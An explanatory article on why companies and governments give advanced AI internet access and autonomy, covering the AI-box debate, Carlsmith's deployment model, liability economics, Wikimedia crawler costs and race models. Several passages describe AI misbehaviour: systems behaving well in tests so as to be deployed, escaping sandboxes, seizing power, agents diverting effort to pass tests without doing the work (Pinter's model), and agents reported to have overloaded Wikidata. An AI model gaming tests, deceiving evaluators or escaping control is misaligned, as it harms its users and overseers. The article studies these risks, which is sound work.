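# Commercial and governmental incentives to give advanced AI internet access and autonomy

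## Why anyone would connect a powerful AI system to the internet

An AI model by itself only turns an input into an output. It affects the world through the channels people attach to it, such as a web connection, an email account, a folder of files, a terminal that runs code, or a payment card. Developers (the companies that train AI models) open some of these channels, and deployers (the businesses and public bodies that use the models) open others. Early writers on AI risk disagreed about whether anyone would do this with a very capable system, since an AI that can reach the internet can also do damage there. Developers have since done it routinely, largely because connected systems that work with little supervision earn more money. Much of the dispute over AI and the internet is about whether the people who earn that money also bear the risk.

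### An answer and a booking

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the cheapest way to fly from Leeds to Lisbon in May. The chatbot lists some flights, and the person opens an airline's website and pays. If the person instead gives the same chatbot a browser and a card number and tells it to book, it compares fares, types in the passenger's name, accepts the airline's conditions and pays.

The two cases may use the same model, but they differ in its *access* (the channels through which it can affect the world) and its *autonomy* (how long and how freely it acts before a person must approve or check what it does). In the second case, the model works as an *AI agent*, a system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps instead of only answering a question.

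Access and autonomy can vary separately. A booking agent might have the traveller's payment card but ask permission before every payment, which is wide access with little autonomy. A coding agent might work alone for a day inside a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment that should keep it from reaching anything outside. Mistakes become more serious as either access or autonomy increases. A booking error can lose the traveller the fare, whereas an error in a list of flights wastes only a few minutes.

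### Whether builders would keep it in a box

Isolation seems an obvious precaution for a system nobody fully trusts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have argued for many years that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they recall that sceptics used to take it for granted that builders would confine a powerful AI and let it speak only to trained, suspicious gatekeepers.

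Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who argued in the early 2010s that advanced AI would by default resemble Google Maps. Google Maps scores the possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the driving to the user. In Karnofsky's account, such software first works out which action would best meet a goal, then either displays the result or carries it out. He thought programmers could nearly always stop at displaying the result, and that a "tool" of this kind would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

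Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI under a dozen metres of concrete would indeed harm nobody, and would be "safe, but useless". People want such a system in order to cure cancer or invent machines, and for that its output has to reach the world somehow. They imagine an AI that may talk to a single person, Alice. If Alice is to build what it designs, and the designs are beyond any human engineer, she will have to do many things she doesn't understand, and at that point she serves as the AI's arms and legs. The box has one hole in it, and everything useful and everything harmful goes through the same hole. (Yudkowsky also once won a bet by persuading someone, in a role-played chat, to let him out of such a box. The argument about Alice doesn't depend on this, and one conversation between two people would be thin evidence about AI anyway.)

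The argument is strongest where nobody can check the AI's work. Alice can't tell a cure from sabotage if she can't follow the design. The argument is much weaker for the booking agent, because the traveller can read the itinerary and the bank can limit spending on the card. There are also many partial restrictions between complete isolation and an open connection. Each gives up some usefulness for some safety, and the argument doesn't show how bad those trade-offs are.

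Yudkowsky and Soares also predict, on commercial grounds, that builders won't try very hard to confine their AIs. An AI that can read email and search the web is more profitable than one that can't. Small firms connect each new model to every tool they can find, and a company that kept its system tightly confined would lose ground to a less careful one. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the same site, they write that companies build agents because it makes business sense and users want them.

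### Systems that advise and systems that act

Gwern's essay, first published in 2016 and revised since, gives the fullest argument for why Karnofsky's tools would lose out. The argument has an economic step and a technical step, and one has held up better than the other.

A human who must approve an AI's decisions limits the speed of the whole system, which can give a firm an economic reason to remove that person. Gwern makes this argument with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the effect of speeding up only part of a process. If the human takes up a share *h* of the total time and the machine becomes *s* times faster, the job takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*s* of its former time. However fast the machine gets, the job can never run at more than 1/*h* times its former speed. In his example, a person who accounts for half the delay in a stock-trading system limits it to twice its present speed.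 If the machine's half becomes ten times faster, the person accounts for about 91% of the remaining time, so there is more to gain from removing the person than there was at the start. A firm might do so even if the AI is worse than the person in some respects.

Human involvement can introduce mistakes as well as slow a system down. In "advanced chess", where people played with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first picked most of the moves themselves. They gradually left more of the moves to the programs, and by around 2007, according to Gwern, victories increasingly came from the human partner's mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. People who mostly approve a machine's choices also lose the skill to judge them. Gwern acknowledges that removing people carries risks too. He cites Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated system ran up huge losses, and notes that no firm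 in that business could keep many humans in the process and stay profitable, which made it hard for anyone to step in when something went wrong.

The technical argument is that acting makes a system better even at giving advice. A system that can choose which data to examine, run a search or try something and see what happens will learn more than one given a fixed set of examples. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from records of human games, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, since an agent that declines to act is a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

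Language models complicate this second step. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, acquired a wide range of abilities by predicting a fixed body of text, without acting on the world. That looks like a success for tools, but Gwern took a different lesson from it, since a model that had only ever predicted text turned out to be good at imitating agents. Who is right may not matter much for internet access, because a developer can train a pure predictor and then attach a browser to it, as in the Lisbon example. The economic step then applies however the model was trained.

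Gwern claims that the pressure to use agents persists, and he expects buyers to prefer them unless they are considerably worse. He also expects law, unusual circumstances and the fear of rare disasters to slow their adoption or keep them out of some uses.

### How someone might decide to deploy a dangerous system

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines at length why a particular group of people would release a system that might turn on them, which commercial pressure alone doesn't explain. Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% a year later. The report considers systems that plan ahead, understand how power works in the real world, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific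 research or military strategy.

He assumes that one such system is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims its developer or user did not intend, and that it will try to gain power in some situations. He uses "deployment" to mean the point at which a system leaves the laboratory and gains real influence, including through people who follow its instructions, so Alice would count.

His answer divides into what the decision-makers believe about the system and what they stand to gain or lose. On the side of gain he lists:

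- profit;
- power, for themselves, their company or their country;
- progress on social problems, such as disease or clean energy;
- prestige;
- the thrill and momentum of scientific discovery;
- the need, real or imagined, to keep up with a competitor;
- the wish to stop somebody else from deploying a similar system first.

He contrasts these with the poor sales of an unreliable product, the legal and reputational damage from a harmful failure, people's fear for themselves and their families, and their concern for others.

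Carlsmith draws this as a diagram and calls it a toy model, which a small calculation can illustrate. Let *B* be the benefit to the decision-makers if the system is safe, *L* their net loss if it isn't, and *p* the probability they assign to its being unsafe. If holding back is worth zero, deployment looks attractive when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, which means *p* is less than *B*/(*B* + *L*). If *B* is $100 million and *L* is $1 billion, the threshold is one in eleven, or about 9%. A board that puts the risk at 5% expects to come out $45 million ahead and approves deployment. If the risk is really 20%, the expected value is minus $120 million. The board can make this mistake without being greedy or reckless, just by underestimating *p*.

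A developer can wrongly conclude from testing that a system is safe. Testers can examine only the situations they think of, and the system will meet others in use. The developer may have put little effort into the tests, or may have no past failures to learn from. A capable enough system might also behave well during testing because good behaviour leads to deployment, in which case a clean test record is very weak evidence of safety.

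Accurate beliefs might not be enough either. Carlsmith points out that a system that will misbehave later can still make money now, and that decision-makers may expect any trouble to be small or easy to contain. *L* also covers only the harm that they suffer or care about, so it can leave out harm to outsiders. And many organisations will make this choice, with different estimates and appetites for risk. Carlsmith likens the problem to the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder in an auction tends to be someone who overestimated the prize. If twenty laboratories make honest but imprecise estimates of the same danger, the first to deploy will probably be one that guessed too low, and rivalry between them makes this worse.

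All of that assumes someone decides to release the system, but Carlsmith also describes *unintentional deployment*, in which a system that should have stayed in its training environment breaks out, or gains influence some other way, without anyone choosing to release it. Because no one is considering a release in such cases, fear of lawsuits and lost sales can help only earlier, by making the developer spend more on the sandbox. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that developers mostly train their models on rented cloud computers that are connected to the internet, so a sandbox is often a software barrier on a networked machine and only as good as that software.

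### The case that caution pays

Carlsmith states and then answers the main objection, that unsafe products drive away customers and cost their makers money. If engineers couldn't build planes that stay in the air, people would stop flying. If a house-cleaning robot kept killing cats, its maker would struggle to sell any. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost an estimated $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

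*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do it. It argues that a new model has little effect until it has been turned into a product and people and organisations have changed how they work. It reports that in August 2024 about 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but the technology accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

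Narayanan and Kapoor expect the process to be slower still where errors have serious consequences, because a system can't learn freely from its mistakes. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, surpassed every human at chess after only hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but on real roads with people on them, and it took more than two decades. Booking travel falls between these cases in their view. It is far less dangerous than driving, but wrong bookings cost too much for an agent to make thousands of them for practice. Narayanan and Kapoor also found that most organisations that predict people's behaviour in fields such as criminal justice and insurance still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old.

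Some writers don't expect anyone to give a consequential job to an untested system. A robot that shoplifted paperclips to fetch them as fast as possible, for example, would be redesigned long before it ran anything important. They argue that badly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense". Their best commercial evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed cautiously and came out ahead. Cruise pushed harder, lost its licence and was due to close, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. However, this is a sample of four companies, and the fourth, Tesla, has also been aggressive, with the eventual consequences still unknown when they wrote.

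Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Gwern that a rule requiring a human to approve every action will usually fail, because the human will start approving actions without checking them or a less safe competitor will take the business. Unlike Gwern, they think companies will turn to other kinds of control: giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, making its actions reversible, monitoring it, cutting it off automatically when it crosses a set limit, and having it refer doubtful cases to a person. The booking agent, for example, could have a card with a £300 limit and buy only refundable tickets. These controls answer much of the worry about ordinary agents, but they do less for Alice, who can't tell which of her instructions are doubtful.

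They also admit that markets don't always reward care. They say social media companies put too little into safety and didn't suffer much for it, partly because it is hard to trace a particular harm to a particular feed. They want regulation to fill such gaps, and they leave military AI out of their analysis.

Carlsmith worries about AI systems that behave well enough, for long enough, that people want to use them. He accepts the objection that nobody will knowingly release an AI that is obviously failing. He imagines scientists who have bred chimpanzees cleverer than any human and keep them in a laboratory, where the chimpanzees design vaccines and business strategies in return for food. The chimpanzees don't care about people and would take power if it got them more food. People let them out anyway because they are useful. When the next pandemic arrives, someone will want their vaccine badly,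 and whoever refuses their help will fall behind whoever accepts it.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples fits this reply well. Epic, a maker of medical software, had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed highly accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors had already concluded. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the case to explain why medicine is slow to adopt complex models, but hospitals did use the tool, and misleadingly good test results are just what Carlsmith worries about. Because the software had no aims, the case supports his point about mistaken belief but has no bearing on power-seeking. Similarly, airlines had already put the 737 MAX into service when Boeing paid its $20 billion.

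### Evidence that would separate the two views

Some of the obvious tests don't help settle the disagreement. Both sides expect a clumsy agent to sell badly, so a failed product isn't evidence for either. Narayanan and Kapoor name the overall pace of adoption as a key metric to track, but it doesn't settle much either, because Carlsmith's argument requires only that some organisations deploy too early. The rest of the economy could take decades to follow. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that gradual early effects don't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Benchmark scores are no better a guide. Narayanan warns, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, that evaluating a model doesn't show whether the products built on it are useful.

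Slow adoption also offers no protection against AI systems that can do harm before customers adopt them. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational change. The same is true of an agent that escapes a test environment. Such an accident would reflect how developers run their laboratories much more than how fast firms adopt AI.

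On the normal-technology view, people give an agent access to a company's files or a customer's card only after it has proved reliable at small tasks. It counts against this view if developers regularly provide such access earlier, while they are still warning users about known faults, and in its favour if they withhold access in the riskiest uses without losing business.

Accidents provide another test, and the history of the system involved matters as much as the damage. If the agent had done poorly in evaluations and the developer released it anyway, the accident would suggest carelessness, which customers and courts know how to punish. If the agent had passed its evaluations and impressed people, the accident would be closer to what Carlsmith fears. The next things to watch would be whether the developer reduced the agent's access, and whether the reduction lasted once a competitor offered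 more.

Evidence about who bore the losses from failures is the hardest to collect. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in the market depends on failures hurting the company responsible, as they hurt Cruise. If someone else bears the losses, a developer could estimate the danger correctly, expect the accident, and still find it profitable to keep the system connected to the internet.

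## Risk as a cost imposed on others, compared with pollution

Suppose a mill dyes cloth beside a river. Each roll costs £8 to make and sells for £10, but the dye that washes into the water does £3 of damage to a fishery downstream. The mill earns £2 a roll, so it keeps producing, even though each roll leaves the mill and the fishery £1 worse off in total. Economists call the £3 a *negative externality*, a cost that an activity imposes on people who are not party to it and that its price does not include.

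The mill could stop the damage with a filter that costs £1 a roll. Anyone who owned both businesses would fit it, but the mill would be spending £1 to save somebody else £3. If the law made the mill pay for the damage, it would buy the filter and still earn £1 a roll.

### A release with invented numbers

The mill does damage with every roll, whereas the damage from releasing a powerful AI system may never happen. Comparing the two therefore requires expected losses, meaning the size of each loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a release earns its developer $10 billion whatever happens afterwards and has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The developer has $500 billion in total, so it can lose no more than that.

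| Whose gains and losses count | Gain | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's | $10 billion | 1% of $500 billion = $5 billion | +$5 billion |
| The developer's, and all the harm | $10 billion | 1% of $5 trillion = $50 billion | −$40 billion |
| The same, and a $40 billion gain to users | $50 billion | $50 billion | 0 |

This can happen even when the developer's board knows the exact probability of harm, because the developer expects to gain from release at any risk below 2%. If the calculation counted all the harm but left out users' gains, the limit would be 0.2%.

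The bottom row of the table adds the users. People usually value a product at more than they pay for it, and the developer's accounts show only what they pay. Users choose to buy, unlike bystanders such as the fishery, but their extra gain belongs in the total just as the harm does. If that gain is $40 billion, the release breaks even. If it is $100 billion, the release is worth making on this reckoning. With the same $100 billion gain and a risk of 2.1%, the developer would be too cautious, because it would expect to lose half a billion dollars on a product that left everyone together $5 billion better off. An externality argument for holding AI back therefore depends on the size of the benefits to users as well as the harm.

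Breaking even on average is also a weak reason to go ahead with a release like this one. It means a 99% chance that people gain $50 billion in total and a 1% chance that they end up $4.95 trillion worse off, and those who lose may never have used the product. Carlsmith writes that the risks a less than fully altruistic decision-maker would accept are very different from those that society as a whole would accept, let alone future generations.

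### When the harm is larger than the company

The developer in the example ignores nine tenths of the possible harm because no court could collect damages for it. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) calls people *judgment-proof* if they can't pay in full what a court finds them liable for. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000. His corporate example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that decides to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

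Shavell finds that a company whose assets are smaller than the harm it could cause may take on risky activities it should avoid, and may take too little care over the ones it does take on. In his model, a company spends *x* on care, which reduces the probability of an accident to *p*(*x*). If an accident would do harm *H*, the best amount of care minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*. A risk-neutral company with assets *y* below *H* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. The smaller *y* is, the less the company spends on care, and below a certain level of assets it spends nothing.

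Suppose that the AI developer could halve its risk, from 1% to 0.5%, by spending $4 billion on safety. The world would avoid $25 billion of expected harm, but the developer would avoid only $2.5 billion of expected loss, so it would not spend the money. A start-up with the same system and only $1 billion to lose would have even less reason to reduce the risk, because its expected loss from the full 1% risk would be $10 million.

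The example so far assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. If the courts treat the $4 billion of safety work as proper care, doing the work removes the developer's entire expected liability of $5 billion, so the spending becomes worthwhile. Shavell shows that negligence gives stronger incentives to take care for this reason. But the careful developer owes nothing for accidents that happen anyway. It releases the system, expects to make $6 billion, and leaves other people with $25 billion of expected harm. Courts must also know what proper care is, which they can probably judge better for a dye works than for a new kind of AI.

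A judgment-proof company has little reason to insure itself voluntarily. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought full cover, 70% of the premium would cover the $70,000 that he would never have had to pay. Governments can require companies to hold minimum assets or insurance. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines both remedies.

### How far the comparison with other industries goes

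Carlsmith compares the release of a possibly dangerous AI system with carbon emissions. Emitters don't pay the full social cost of their carbon, and many people think this is a main reason emissions stay so high. A developer seeking profit or power could likewise make a choice that is rational for itself and very bad for everyone else.

He also says the comparison is imperfect, because people who emit carbon suffer little from their own emissions, and suffer late, while people who release an AI that seizes power could lose everything themselves, perhaps immediately. A board that understood this would add the possible loss of its members' own lives to the $500 billion.

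This is a real difference, but it gives less protection than hoped, because a single release may add very little to the danger. If each release carried an independent 1% chance of disaster, fifty releases would carry a chance of about 40%, although no one deciding on a release faced more than 1%. Carlsmith adds that people have often knowingly risked death for glory, military victory, a cause or a scientific discovery. He thinks some would accept a risk of their own destruction, though probably not an overwhelming one, for a large enough prize.

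Pollution is also passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but, as Carlsmith puts it, it isn't *trying* to spread. A misaligned system that wanted power would work against the people trying to stop it. A fishery owner can count the dead fish and bill the mill that polluted the water, but the damage from such a system could keep growing while people fought it.

Unlike the mill, Boeing bore much of the cost of its 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, through cancelled orders and $20 billion of direct costs, though no payment could compensate the people who died. Everyone knew whose aircraft had crashed, airlines could buy from another manufacturer, and Boeing was rich enough to pay. An AI developer might well face the same discipline if its product's failure was visible, could be traced to the company, and caused damage the company could afford to pay for. But the $5 trillion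 disaster in the example is 250 times as large as Boeing's direct costs, and harm from many systems at once would be much harder to trace to one company.

Drug companies are a better test of what competition does, since they, like AI developers, gain a lot by being first. Carlsmith points out that this incentive hasn't led to a race to the bottom on safety. He suggests, tentatively, that market forces, regulation and legal liability have raised minimum safety standards far enough, and that they also make companies bear many of the costs that would otherwise fall on outsiders. AI developers could end up in the same position, but competition alone wouldn't put them there.

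Companies can also profit at the expense of their own customers. O'Reilly's *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* (2024) argues that the most foreseeable AI risks come from conflicts between how a company makes money and society's interests. Its main precedent is advertising on Amazon. The sponsored products that shoppers clicked most were on average 17% more expensive than the alternatives, and Amazon's own algorithms ranked them 33% lower. Amazon disputed the conclusions and said the research overstated limited data. If O'Reilly is right, the shoppers are getting a bad deal, but they are party to it and can shop elsewhere, unlike the fishery or someone whose website an AI company's software visits uninvited.

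### What crawlers cost Wikimedia

AI companies use crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk, to collect training material and find facts for chatbots' answers. Website owners pay for the servers that respond. This external cost arises without any catastrophe, and people have already measured some of it.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, has published the best-known figures. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, reported that demand had grown significantly since the start of 2024, especially for the 144 million images, videos and other files on Wikimedia Commons. The bandwidth that people and bots used to download such files rose by 50% from January 2024, according to *Mining the commons*, an essay on AI companies' use of Wikipedia. Crawlers also target the foundation's bug tracker and the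 site where its programmers review code, according to its slides *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*.

Bots cost Wikimedia more to serve per page view than people do. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) reports that bots account for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. Their requests more often have to go to Wikimedia's core data centre, which uses far more resources. On a rough calculation, a bot's page view was about three and a half times as likely as a person's to create this expensive traffic.

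The 50% and 65% are the latest percentages, which Wikimedia was still citing in October 2026, but they don't measure that month's traffic. In November, the Wikimedia Foundation's *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (2026) reported that automated page views had increased continuously since early 2025. It acknowledged that some of this traffic helps to spread free knowledge, but said most of it puts a heavy load on the servers. The Foundation can't make exact long-term comparisons because many bot operators disguise their traffic as human and its detection methods improved in March 2025 and again in June 2026. It discards detailed logs to protect readers' privacy, so it can't apply the newest method to data more than 90 days old.

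AI agents can also add to the load. The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) describes millions of automated requests by agents that it believes OpenAI was operating. The agents crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the service that answers questions from Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts. The Foundation says this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May 2026. Half of outside queries timed out during the outage, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), a news article that cites Wikimedia's incident report. Wikimedia has not given a cost for the outage.

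This case closely resembles the mill. Crawling benefits the company that does it, a charity and its donors pay the cost, and each crawler adds only a little. It is weaker evidence about disasters, because nobody can use a bandwidth bill to estimate the chance of a $5 trillion loss.

The companies have started to bear part of the cost. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others now pay Wikimedia for access. *Mining the commons* says this could be read narrowly as cost recovery, but it also raises concerns about fencing off a shared resource for private gain. In March 2026, Wikimedia also announced limits on automated requests, citing an "unsustainable load", in a notice copied in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026). Smaller sites have fewer options. Techdirt reports that many open-source software projects are struggling with crawlers, and that suing the companies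 responsible isn't practical for them.

Payments for servers may not cover everything Wikimedia loses. When a chatbot answers from Wikipedia, readers have less reason to visit the site, and Wikimedia says fewer visitors means fewer people who become editors or donors. In its user research, Wikimedia identified search summaries and AI chatbots as key reasons why people visit less often.

### Prices and shared risk in Pinter's model

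A company can impose risk on others even if it bears its full share of any disaster. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models how this can happen. When disaster strikes in the model, every firm and every worker loses the same fraction of income, so no one can avoid the loss by going bankrupt. But each firm is too small to change the probability of disaster, so it treats that probability as given.

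Each firm in the model owns some computing capacity, *A*, and gives it to an AI agent. The agent spends part of it on useful work and diverts the rest, *b*, to a task the owner never authorised. In Pinter's running example, a software company's agent puts effort into passing performance tests without delivering the software the tests were meant to check. The owner knows the agent tends to do this but can't directly control how it uses the capacity.

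The agent chooses *b* to maximise

*m*(*X*)Π(*A* − *b*) + *f*(*b*), where *m* = 1 − *q* + *ρq*.

Π is the firm's profit from the capacity left for useful work, and *f*(*b*) is the agent's score on the unauthorised task. The score rises with *b*, but each extra unit adds less. *X* is the total diversion by all agents in the economy, and *q* is the chance of a common disaster, which rises with *X*. If the disaster happens, people keep a fraction *ρ* of their income, so *m* is the fraction of profit a firm can expect to keep. With a 10% chance of a disaster that destroys half of all income, *m* is 0.95.

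An agent that diverts any capacity keeps diverting until one more unit would add as much to its score as it would take away from expected profit. Prices affect where it stops. Suppose agents at all the software companies divert more capacity to passing tests. The companies then have less useful AI work to combine with human work, so they want fewer engineers at the going wage. Pinter assumes a fixed supply of labour, so the wage falls until every engineer has a job again. The lower wage makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable at the margin, even though total profits have fallen. This gives the agents a reason to divert less, which Pinter calls *price discipline*.

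This restraint works only because the agent's aims include the firm's profit. An agent might come to have that aim if the company's revenue paid for its computing budget. An agent that cared only about its score would divert everything, whatever happened to wages. Pinter's conclusion that markets restrain misaligned agents therefore applies to agents that are already partly aligned.

Shared risk weakens the restraint. As agents divert more, disaster becomes more likely, so firms expect to keep less of their profit and *m* falls. The agent's score doesn't fall, because *m* multiplies only the profit in the formula. For example, a coding agent can get credit for passing a test today even if a disaster later eliminates the income from the software. The unauthorised task therefore becomes relatively more attractive, and the agents divert still more. Pinter notes that this feedback would disappear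 if a disaster reduced the score in the same proportion as profit.

As a result, the same economy can settle at very different levels of diversion. In one illustration, with a disaster severe enough to destroy 99% of income, Pinter finds equilibria at which agents divert about 3%, 35% and 87% of capacity. Putting the lowest figure into his formulas gives a disaster risk of about 14%, and the highest gives about 99%. At the high level, useful AI work is so scarce that an extra unit is worth about five times as much as at the low level, so price discipline still operates. But firms there expect to keep only about 2% of their profits, compared with 86% at the low level, so the higher value of useful work isn't enough to draw agents back. The middle equilibrium is unstable, so a small error in agents' expectations would lead them away from it.

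In the model, misaligned aims don't always lead to misaligned behaviour. If agents give the score little enough weight, there is an equilibrium in which they all do only useful work. For some of those weights, there is also a high-diversion equilibrium, so expecting other agents to behave badly can be enough to make bad behaviour worthwhile.

### Too much AI capacity, or too little

Pinter next lets owners choose how much capacity to buy. Each owner predicts how its own agent will use the capacity, but takes wages and the risk of disaster as given. When all owners buy more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, so agents divert more of the new capacity than any owner expected. The extra diversion raises the risk of disaster, which pushes agents further towards their scores and makes people more likely to lose income.

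The added danger works like the mill's dye. The wage effect has no counterpart in the mill example, because it does harm only by changing what the agents do. In Pinter's one-sector economy, both effects work in the same direction, and a small cut in capacity by all firms together makes people better off, provided that agents are diverting something and the risk feedback is too weak to sustain itself. In his numerical example, the best level of capacity is about 14% below the market level.

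The result can reverse when there are two sectors. Suppose final products combine software with consumer devices, and agents at software companies divert much of their capacity while those at device makers divert almost none. If device makers buy more AI capacity, they produce more devices, and software becomes relatively scarce. The price of software rises, useful software work pays better, and the software agents return some of their capacity to it. Device makers ignore this benefit, so they buy too little capacity.

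In Pinter's numerical example, the agents divert about 61% of capacity in one sector and 0.25% in the other. Expanding the second sector slightly reduces total diversion and makes people better off. He tested 27 combinations of how strongly the agents valued their scores. Expanding that sector was beneficial in 25 of them, although it reduced total diversion in only 14. In the other 11, the gain from better use of capacity outweighed the extra danger. The effect depends on the two goods being hard to substitute for each other. If customers can easily replace software with devices, the price of software doesn't rise enough to draw the agents back.

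To correct the market, a government could put a charge on each unit of AI capacity and return the money to households. In the two-sector example, a small charge on the heavily diverting sector makes people better off, because capacity there falls and capacity in the other sector rises slightly. The same charge on the other sector makes them worse off. A common charge on both helps, but less than charging the heavily diverting sector alone. Its benefit is tiny, since a charge equal to 10% of the average marginal cost of installing capacity is worth only as much to people as a 0.047% rise in consumption. Pinter says that setting charges sector by sector would require precise calibration. A factory's neighbours can measure what comes out of its pipe, but an AI regulator using this model would need to know how much work the agents were quietly failing to do and how prices in other industries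 would respond.

Owners could also pay to check their agents' work, for example with hidden tests. In the model, more checking doesn't always help, because it raises useful production and wages, and higher wages make useful AI work less profitable again. Moving a little money from capacity to checking does help.

Pinter assumes that each agent is too small to affect wages or the common risk, which is strange if the same few developers supply many firms. He therefore tries a version in which one controller directs many companies' agents. The controller considers the danger that diversion creates for all its clients, which encourages useful work, but it also considers that diversion lowers their wage bills, which discourages useful work. Either effect can prevail, so putting more firms under one controller might reduce or increase diversion.

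### Where Pinter's estimates came from

The diversion figures of 3%, 61% and 87% are illustrative and follow from parameters Pinter chose. To get a sense of realistic magnitudes, he collected twelve assessments from AI models, three each from a Claude, a Gemini, a GPT and a Grok model, although he couldn't verify the exact versions or settings. For a scenario of 10,000 software companies over one year, he asked how strongly the agents would value their scores relative to profit, how likely a shared disaster would be if the agents diverted 10% of capacity, and how much income people would keep if it happened.

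The central answers imply that agents would divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, with a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of disaster. Each set of answers produces a single equilibrium, and shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. On these numbers, the dangerous feedback has little effect, though Pinter adds "for now".

This result is not a measurement. Pinter points out that most of the models had supplied a low level of diversion to begin with, and the calculation added only the small effect of shared risk. He also asked for scenarios, and two of the 36 he received imply disaster probabilities of about 68% and 83%. He could produce three equilibria again by combining values from within the ranges in a single response, though none of the models had proposed that combination. Asking AI models how often AI agents neglect their work is also awkward. Pinter treats the exercise as exploratory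 and suggests estimating the model from data on how much capacity real agents divert and how they respond to rewards and prices.

The model also leaves out people who own no share in the benefits. Pinter mentions the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a case of agents affecting systems outside their own firm. But in his equations, the same households own the firms, receive all the wages and profits, and suffer the disaster together, as if one household owned both a polluting mill and the fishery it damages. Even under this assumption, the market still produces the wrong amount of AI.

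## How rivalry lowers safety, in a model of 2013

Unlike the firms in Pinter's economy, AI developers often try to be first. A company that expects the first very capable system to win most of the market may drop precautions it would otherwise take. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled how far such cuts would go. Economists who model AI races still cite and dispute the paper.

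### The rules of the race

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

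A team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.5 scores 0.2 and loses to a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.3. The less able team wins because it is less careful, and its AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The remaining quantity, μ, is the upper limit on a team's capability, and it sets how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is a small gain if capabilities range up to 10 but a decisive one if they range only up to 0.5.

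### How far a team will cut

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The teams are all in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Armstrong and colleagues thought this case was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

Now let one team lower its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning gives it an expected *s*, whereas a win by an equally careful rival gives it *s*(1 − *e*), so winning is worth *se* more than losing. The gain from the cut is therefore ε*se*/μ. The cost is that the team's AI becomes more dangerous by ε, but this matters only if the team wins, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal:

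*se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety and there is no disaster.

With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, a team that cuts safety by 0.01 when both start at 0.6 gains 0.006 and loses 0.005, so it cuts. At 0.5 the gain and the loss are both 0.005, so the teams stop cutting, with a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The extra rivals lower safety by making each team less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer for its own carelessness, not by making a cut more useful for winning the race.

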